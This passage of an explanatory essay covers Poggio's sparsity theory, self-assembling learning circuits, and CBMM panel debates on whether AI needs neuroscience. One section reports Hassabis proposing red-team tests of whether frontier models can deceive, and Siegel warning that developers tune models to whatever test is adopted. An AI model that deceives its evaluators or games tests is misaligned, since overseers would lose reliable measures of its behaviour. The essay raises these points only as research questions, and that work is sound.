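Other functions contain a simple term that a network can learn first. When bits are written as +1 and −1, the parity of a group is the product of its bits. In the function x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, the network can learn x1 from the first term alone. Once it uses x1, it can detect the effect of x2, and then that of x3. Researchers call these staircase functions and have proved that some deep networks can learn them efficiently, one layer at a time.

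Poggio's second principle, genericity, is the conjecture that real tasks are more like staircases than like parity. Poggio and Gabrieli describe a generic function as one that keeps its general character when the zero point of its inputs shifts. They also expect it to have strong low-order terms, such as linear terms, in which one input affects the answer regardless of the others. The two properties seem related. For example, the product x1x2 has no linear terms, but adding 0.5 to each input turns it into x1x2 + 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.25, which has two. A function without linear terms therefore depends on a special choice of zero, so genericity rules out such functions, including parity.

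The conjecture is plausible for photographs, where brightness has no natural zero point that matters to recognition. But to test it, researchers would have to measure the low-order terms of real tasks before training. If the only evidence that a task is generic is that gradient descent learned it, the principle doesn't explain why gradient descent succeeded.

Danhofer and colleagues have a better-supported remedy, which is to train the network on the intermediate steps. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the running parity is 1, 1, 0, 1. A network trained on these running values only has to learn how to combine the last value with the next bit, which has just four cases. Poggio gives this as one reason why language models work, since they learn to predict each next word, and a written argument or calculation contains many of its own intermediate steps. Here too the theory came after the engineering,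 as engineers had already found by experiment that language models solve harder problems when they write out their reasoning.

### What the principle explains

In *A Perspective* (2026), Poggio argues that the theory applies to all AI because all AI runs on digital computers. This breadth is a drawback for explaining why some systems succeed. A shallow network and a spam filter that misses most spam also run on computers, so the functions they compute are compositionally sparse too. Sparsity alone therefore cannot explain why other systems do better.

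The function a machine computes may also differ from the one its designers want. Running on a computer guarantees that the machine's function is sparse, but not that a task such as recognizing a friend's face is efficiently computable. The best evidence for that may be that machines now do it. If so, the argument would be inferring sparsity from the success of AI, when Poggio needs to derive that success from sparsity.

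The principle is more useful for comparing one network with another. Poggio arrived at it by asking why convolutional networks do so much better on images than networks in which every unit takes input from the whole image. In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from a small patch, and the same filter is used all over the image. Poggio's theory attributes the advantage to the small patches. Researchers could test this by building networks with small patches but a different filter at each location.

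Poggio also predicts that engineers should be able to remove most of the weights in certain transformer layers, leaving each unit with only a few connections, and lose little accuracy. He cites signs that some language models still work with up to 99 percent of their weights removed. This is encouraging, but his theorem guarantees only that some sparse network computes the function. The trained network may compute it differently, so failing to prune that network would not refute the theorem.

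The theorem may not cover the whole brain, because it applies only to what a computer can do efficiently. Poggio draws a comparison with the weather. A computer can simulate it, but the measurements must become exponentially more precise as the forecast reaches further ahead. Emotions, drives and the regulation of the body might be similar, if they depend on many processes that all affect one another at once. Language and reasoning seem easier to break into parts. Poggio says it would be ironic if machines could reproduce these more easily than the work of older parts of the brain.

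He told Brain Inspired that this was a bit of science fiction and that he thought it unlikely. He also said he knew of no evidence across species that brains use compositional sparsity. The visual cortex does look something like his tree, since neurons in V1 respond to small patches of an image and neurons in later areas to larger ones. But the principle has been proved only for computers, and its application to brains is still a conjecture.

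### Networks that build their own learning machinery

A shared way of learning would be a more direct link. Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent with backpropagation, which sends the error backward from the output and works out how much each connection contributed to it. The backward path must use exactly the same connection strengths as the forward path. Synapses carry signals in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections that somehow copied the strengths of the first. *Self-Assembly of a Biologically Plausible Learning Circuit*, by Liao, Ziyin and colleagues, describes a consensus among neuroscientists that the brain is unlikely to do this. Poggio agreed and, because of his doubts, avoided using backpropagation even in machines, a decision he now considers a mistake.

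Earlier researchers had found that networks can learn even when the backward connections are random and fixed, a method called feedback alignment. But someone still had to pair each forward neuron with its own backward channel. "The brain has to organize itself," Qianli Liao, who works with Poggio, said in Michalowski's *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (2026). In *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024) start with random connections and let the pairing form by itself. The finished version appeared in October 2026 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

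Their network has two streams of neurons. The forward stream turns an image into an answer, and then the feedback stream carries the error back down. Random connections link the streams in both directions, but these links only deliver teaching signals and cannot make a neuron fire. Every connection changes by a similar local rule. In the forward stream, a synapse changes in proportion to its input times the teaching signal that reaches the same neuron. All connections also decay slightly at each step.

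The decay brings the links between the streams into line. If matching links in the two directions have the same learning rate, they receive the same change at each step, so they differ only because of their random starting values. Decay shrinks that difference by a fixed fraction each time. With an illustrative decay of 1 percent per step, less than 1 percent of the difference would remain after 500 steps.

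Liao and colleagues prove this, and also that the network follows a form of gradient descent if the feedback path as a whole stays close to the forward path. They saw the paths stay close in successful runs but have no proof that this must happen. In one network with four hidden layers, chosen to illustrate the problem, the mismatch between the paths grew and training broke down. The proof about the links assumes equal learning rates in both directions, so it may not cover the benchmark networks, which apparently did best with the highest rate on links from the feedback stream to the forward one.

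The network matched or slightly beat backpropagation on six of seven sets of images and was 0.05 percentage points worse on the seventh. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it got 51.9 percent right, against 50.4 for backpropagation and 47.9 for feedback alignment. When only the forward connections could change, it got about 40 percent, no better than a network without nonlinear units. All these networks were small and simple, and large vision models get about 99 percent on the same photographs, so the comparison shows little about learning in large models.

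The network did best when the feedback stream had five to eight times as many connections as the forward stream. This resembles parts of the brain's visual system, where feedback connections also greatly outnumber forward ones.

In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, a *PNAS* commentary, Huh (2026) points out several obstacles to finding such a circuit in the cortex. The feedback stream does not account for which forward neurons are silent, so its teaching signals are less precise than those of backpropagation, and small errors build up as they pass through more layers. The network also finishes processing a still image before learning from it, whereas a brain receives continuous input. Nobody has yet found cortical connections that deliver teaching signals without contributing to a neuron's ordinary activity.

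There is some evidence for the teaching signals. In February 2026, according to MIT, a team led by Mark Harnett, one of Liao's co-authors, reported that neurons in mice receive individualized error signals. The mice were learning to control particular neurons through a brain-computer interface. Such signals fit Liao's circuit, but also other schemes in which neurons receive separate corrections. To tell the schemes apart, Liao and colleagues propose checking which of the four sets of connections exist in a brain area and which change with learning. Feedback alignment requires only the forward connections to change, while their circuit requires all four sets to change.

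## Brain science beside scaling: the debate and the record

While Poggio looked for principles, AI companies were advancing mainly by scaling up models, training data and computing power. CBMM invited several people behind this progress to its panels. By 2023, two of the most prominent had come to expect brain science to contribute much less to AI.

### What machines lacked in 2014

In CBMM's recorded panel *The Road to Intelligence* (2014), Poggio asked whether engineers could build intelligent machines without worrying about neuroscience. He expected companies like Google to make progress within five years, but said nobody had any idea how to build a machine that could answer questions about a scene that any person could answer.

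The panelists had different ideas about what was missing. Winston thought it was the ability to understand stories. Tenenbaum stressed an intuitive understanding of physics and of other people's minds. He moved some objects toward the edge of a table and said this would make the audience nervous, because people work out the forces in a scene without trying. He suggested that the brain runs something like the software that simulates physics in video games, and he couldn't easily see how a network would learn it by gradient descent. Laura Schulz, who studies children's learning at MIT, said that people can see castles, graveyards or riots in a pile of blocks. She suspected that more data and layers might not produce this kind of invention.

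Shimon Ullman, a computer vision researcher at Israel's Weizmann Institute, worried that networks at the time needed huge numbers of hand-labeled pictures, and that the labels had to be more detailed for a network to notice more. Babies learn without labels, and Ullman proposed that they are born with a tendency to notice things that move other things, which draws their attention to hands. His group found that when a hand first touches an object, the person is looking at the object more than 90 percent of the time. A baby who looks from the hand to the face can therefore learn to tell where people are looking. This later helps with learning nouns, since speakers tend to look at what they are naming.

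Geoffrey Hinton, by then at Google, answered that researchers should check whether something can be learned before calling it innate. He said neuroscientists had been confident that the patches of color-sensitive cells in a monkey's visual cortex were innate, but a simple learning algorithm then produced a similar layout from patches of natural images. He acknowledged that the network needed one piece of built-in structure: its units had only local connections.

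Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman turned one side of this debate into a research program in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), first published as a CBMM memo. They wanted machines to build causal models of the world instead of only recognizing patterns, to start with intuitive theories of physics and psychology, and to combine old concepts into new ones. One of their examples was the Atari game *Frostbite*, where a DeepMind network scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player, even though the network had practiced for about 924 hours and the player for about two.

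The critics described the machines of the time accurately. But language models learn by predicting the next word, which is already in the text, so nobody has to label it. Engineers thus got around Ullman's problem without giving machines a baby's innate tendencies. They used far more data instead, so the contrast in *Frostbite* between a person's experience and a machine's remained as large as ever.

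### Changed minds

By 2020, the center's leaders no longer thought a machine had to copy the brain. In CBMM's *Panel Discussion* (2020), held during the summer course, someone asked whether a machine needs to be based on the brain to think. Stefanie Tellex, a roboticist at Brown University, said it definitely does not, because computation can run on any hardware that is fast enough. Poggio and Kreiman agreed. Their answer contradicts the NSF's strong version of the founding claim.

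On April 4, 2023, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Poggio moderated a panel that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences advertised as "the ultimate battle for general intelligence" between transformers and humans. According to *CBMM AI Panel Discussion*, the panel's topics included whether transformers work like the brain and whether they can match or exceed people. Nine years earlier, a CBMM panel had discussed what machines lacked.

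Hinton revealed at the tenth-anniversary panel that October that he had changed his mind. In 2014 he had compared AI and neuroscience to two magnets that would snap together once they were close enough. He thought that making AI work better would at some point mean making it more like the brain. According to CBMM's transcript of the panel, he said he had believed for 50 years that more brain-like AI would work a bit better, and "I no longer really believe that." Engineers can make many identical copies of a digital model, and a model can store much more knowledge in each connection than a brain can. He now thought digital intelligence might simply be a better form of intelligence, one that could not evolve because it uses too much energy. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* adds that artificial networks can easily use a wider range of mathematical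 operations than biological ones.

Hassabis, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, largely agreed. He had come to this view four or five years earlier, when larger models kept improving as predicted. Before that, he might have argued that a machine needed a body or a simulated world to form abstract concepts. He now thought "there is this other way to do it." He compared the internet to the coal and oil that powered the Industrial Revolution. Without those fuels, people would have had to go straight to nuclear or solar power. He still saw room for ideas from neuroscience, for example about memory, but thought their influence had perhaps passed its peak.

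Hassabis's comparison to fossil fuels also gives a good reason to study the brain, though he did not say so. Fossil fuels run out, and companies may also exhaust the supply of useful text. If they do, a method that needs much less text will be very valuable. Children learn without reading the internet, so studying the brain may help researchers find such a method.

Sutskever thought AI might borrow one, two or three more big ideas from the brain, but that choosing them would take "incredible taste," since neuroscientists have collected an enormous number of facts and many may be incidental. Manolis Kellis, an MIT computational biologist, soon raised an example when he asked whether the brain's dozens of types of neuron matter for intelligence. Hinton guessed that they help, but that a brain could do pretty well with far fewer. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*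 (2025) suggests more hopefully that this diversity could show how to improve AI. The only way anyone on the panel offered to settle such questions was to try an idea and see if it works, and AI companies can do that faster than a university center.

Perona disagreed with the others about whether intelligent machines need bodies. He said correlations are enough for a machine that only predicts, but a machine that acts on the world has to understand causes, which requires being able to experiment. This argument supports building robots more than it supports recording from neurons. Siegel's goal, as always, was not to improve AI.

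### What AI took from neuroscience

Still, the panelists credited neuroscience with the artificial neuron, learning by changing the strength of connections, and distributed representation, in which many units together encode a concept. Hinton added three smaller techniques: dropout, layer normalization and rectified linear units, which output zero until their input passes a threshold. Hassabis named reinforcement learning and memory replay, in which a system learns again from stored experience.

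The origin of dropout is less clear than Hinton suggested. The method switches off randomly chosen units during training, so that no unit can rely on particular others. Hinton said the idea came from thinking about neurons that occasionally fail to fire. But *Dropout* (2014), his paper with Nitish Srivastava and colleagues, motivates the method by analogy with evolution, in which sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so a gene has to work well with a random set of partners. Hinton may have had both ideas, but dropout is weak evidence that engineers need neuroscience.

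In reinforcement learning, AI also influenced neuroscience. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method in which a program predicts future reward and corrects itself by the error in its prediction. They drew on psychologists' studies of how animals learn to expect rewards. Wolfram Schultz and other neuroscientists later found that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal much the same error, and the method helped them interpret their recordings. AI had drawn mainly on research on behavior here, which fits Tenenbaum's remark in 2014 that, for hard problems of understanding, psychology had so far supplied better constraints than neuroscience.

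Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, used citations to trace the exchange between neuroscience and AI. He wrote in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that recent advances in AI owe neuroscience "surprisingly little" in their machinery. The connection is growing, but much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts, while neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI. A reply listed in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* objects that citations may underestimate the influence, because people also carry ideas between the fields. Hinton's rectified linear units are an example. He remembered two colleagues telling him that his earlier units were poor models of neurons, and a conversation like that may never appear in a list of references.

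AI companies still hire neuroscientists. Jones (2025), in *Now hiring*, called neuroscientist the hottest job at AI companies and described one who had left New York University for Meta that September. But neuroscientists may be valuable for reasons other than their knowledge of the brain, since Hassabis mainly wanted them for their skill at analyzing complicated systems.

### The proposal to test frontier models

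At the anniversary panel, Hassabis said that in CBMM's place he would stay out of the race to build the largest models and study the ones that companies had built. He believed the leading labs would give outside researchers early access for analysis and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). He wanted to know, for example, whether the models were capable of deception, which would first require a definition of deception that researchers could test rigorously. He called this work urgent for safety and thought independent academic institutes should join it.

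Sutskever supported the idea but said it would be hard, because a model that solves a difficult math problem may have reasoned its way to the answer or seen something similar in training. He also asked for forecasts of what AI would be able to do in a year or two. Siegel warned that developers tune their models to whatever test people adopt, so a badly chosen test leads to models that are good at the wrong things. A neuroscientist in the audience welcomed the proposal but said such work costs money and doesn't suit a field that rewards laboratories for finding a result and explaining it.

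The Quest took up part of this. It had taken steps toward an Intelligence Observatory by October 2024, according to the MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Quest for Intelligence annual report 2024* (2024), and it launched the project within the following year. The MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence's *Intelligence Observatory* describes a platform for giving the same psychological tests to people and models on a large scale. In a typical experiment, participants see an image briefly and then answer a question, such as whether there was a dog on the left. The MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Intelligence Observatory* illustrates this with a photograph of a statue of Franklin Roosevelt and his terrier. Researchers can then compare people's mistakes with a model's, as with the Turing++ questions.

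This is close to the controlled behavioral testing that Hassabis endorsed on the panel. But the Observatory is starting with human vision in three-dimensional scenes, and its published plans include no red-teaming or tests for deception. The Quest's language researchers have come closer to the proposal with Elements of World Knowledge, a test of how well language models reason about physical and social situations. The MIT Quest for Intelligence reported in 2025 that Stanford was adding the test to its own evaluation of language models. The test measures ability, however, so a model that deceives people could still do well on it.

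Safety was not one of the center's main stated aims, nor is it one of the Quest's. The Siegel Family Endowment's *Insights* describes the Quest's goal as understanding and replicating intelligence to address problems that current AI cannot solve. The closest things to safety work in the Quest's 2025 report are a project on chatbots whose answers people can audit and half the funding for a postdoc in MIT's program on the social and ethical responsibilities of computing. The center had people with the skills Hassabis wanted, but it organized them to explain human intelligence.

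### The founding claim in December 2026

Near the end of the anniversary panel, Poggio asked whether GPT-4 or a successor could state, not prove, a new, non-trivial mathematical conjecture within five years. Sutskever asked if he was sure the current model couldn't. Hassabis distinguished three levels of creativity: averaging what one has seen, extending it (as when DeepMind's AlphaGo found new moves in Go), and inventing something like Go itself. He put a great mathematician's conjecture at the third level, which he thought AI would reach but had not reached yet. Poggio agreed. Hinton said that people kept naming things neural networks would never do, and that proving theorems had once been one of them.

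The five years run until October 2028, but AI has already done the harder thing. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the fastest way to multiply two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, as Andreas Maier described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. OpenAI had published the method in October, so a person or a model presumably suspected that it was the best possible before the proof was complete. That suspicion was a non-trivial conjecture, though it may have come from a person rather than AI.

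Nobody understands how human intelligence emerges from brain activity, including the people who built these systems. The NSF was therefore wrong to claim that building "truly smart" machines required this understanding, unless the phrase refers to something the systems still lack. The systems do consist of artificial neurons, but AI had borrowed that idea from brain science decades before CBMM opened.

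One ability they may lack is learning quickly in an unfamiliar situation, which Lake and his co-authors emphasized. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with environments that a player has to figure out. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's results in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The 30-point gap suggests that the model still depends on how engineers connect it to a task, but people's advantage had nearly disappeared in eight months.

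Robots are further behind. In 2020, Tellex proposed the goal of a robot that can enter any indoor space, however cluttered, and fetch whatever object a person names. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success, but a production line is much more predictable than a stranger's kitchen. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Perona's argument about bodies has held up better than most of the doubts about language and reasoning.

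### The case for the brain now

The best remaining argument concerns how much data models need. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026), Surya Ganguli, a Stanford physicist and neuroscientist, writes that a large language model trains on about ten trillion words, 100,000 times the roughly 100 million that a person hears or reads. A person would need some 240,000 years to read that much. Ganguli recommends teaching machines more the way people teach children, with lessons in a sensible order and a chance to experiment.

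Hinton had questioned this kind of comparison in 2023. He said people were comparing an MIT undergraduate with an untrained network, and that a trained language model learns a new task from nearly as few examples as the student. The two claims are compatible, since Hinton was talking about learning one more task and Ganguli about all the learning before it. The gap Ganguli described matters most to a company that is running out of training data, while someone who uses a finished model may never notice it.

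Ganguli's energy figures compare rates of use. A brain runs on 20 watts, and training a model can take tens of megawatts, about a million times as much. The gap in total energy is smaller because a brain takes years to learn. Twenty watts for 20 years comes to 3.5 megawatt-hours, while training at 20 megawatts for 100 days would use 48,000 megawatt-hours, or about 14,000 times as much. Unlike a brain, the trained model can also be copied for millions of people to use. Ganguli thinks closing the remaining gap may require new hardware that computes slowly and unreliably, as neurons do.

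He also points out that tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, still fool AI systems. His claim that only humans can leap to radically new ideas is harder to defend after the autumn's results in mathematics, although proving a theorem is still different from inventing general relativity.

The MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence is working on the data gap directly. In its project on child-like learning, researchers are studying whether they can build AI that "starts like a baby and learns like a child." Tenenbaum's team is modeling the common sense that babies start with and how they extend it over their first 18 months. By mid-2025, the researchers had built models that recover three-dimensional scenes from real videos and predict what will happen next much as people do. They had also developed better ways to measure a baby's surprise at impossible events. But the Quest has not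 announced a machine that learns like a child, and researchers are still working out what children understand. In 2026, the Quest reported that three-year-olds understand cause and effect well in the abstract but may be weaker on the mechanisms.

The team behind a second project, now called Cognitive Compute, wants to match and exceed the speed, robustness and flexibility of human intelligence with 100 to 1,000 times less computation than deep learning. It uses probabilistic programs, which grew out of the idea that Tenenbaum defended in 2014. Such a program describes how objects, light and a camera produce an image, with probabilities for whatever is unknown. To interpret a picture, the computer works backward to the scenes that most likely produced it. Because people wrote the description, they can read and correct it.

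The team's first prototype of a vision system, Gen3D, learns in real time on a single graphics processor. According to the Quest's 2025 report, it outperformed video transformers that had trained for more than 500 processor-hours. This is promising, but 500 hours is very little training by industry standards, and the result does not show that the advantage would hold against the largest models. Another system, GenLM, steers a language model while it writes. It keeps several partial answers going at once, gives more weight to those that satisfy the rules of the task, and drops the others. With it, small models beat models more than eight times larger at tasks such as writing database queries. That is well short of 100 times, and these tasks have strict rules that a program can check. GenLM also needs a language model to steer, so it reduces the scale needed for such tasks but does not replace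 scaling.

Both systems come from cognitive science and statistics rather than from copying neurons. A separate theory describes how spiking neurons might carry out the same calculations, and in 2025 the team was still planning the first behavioral tests of that theory. In *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, Sussillo (2026) discusses the relationship between neuroscience and AI after almost two decades at Google and Meta. The Transmitter's introduction to the interview predicts that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term, which fits the Quest's position.
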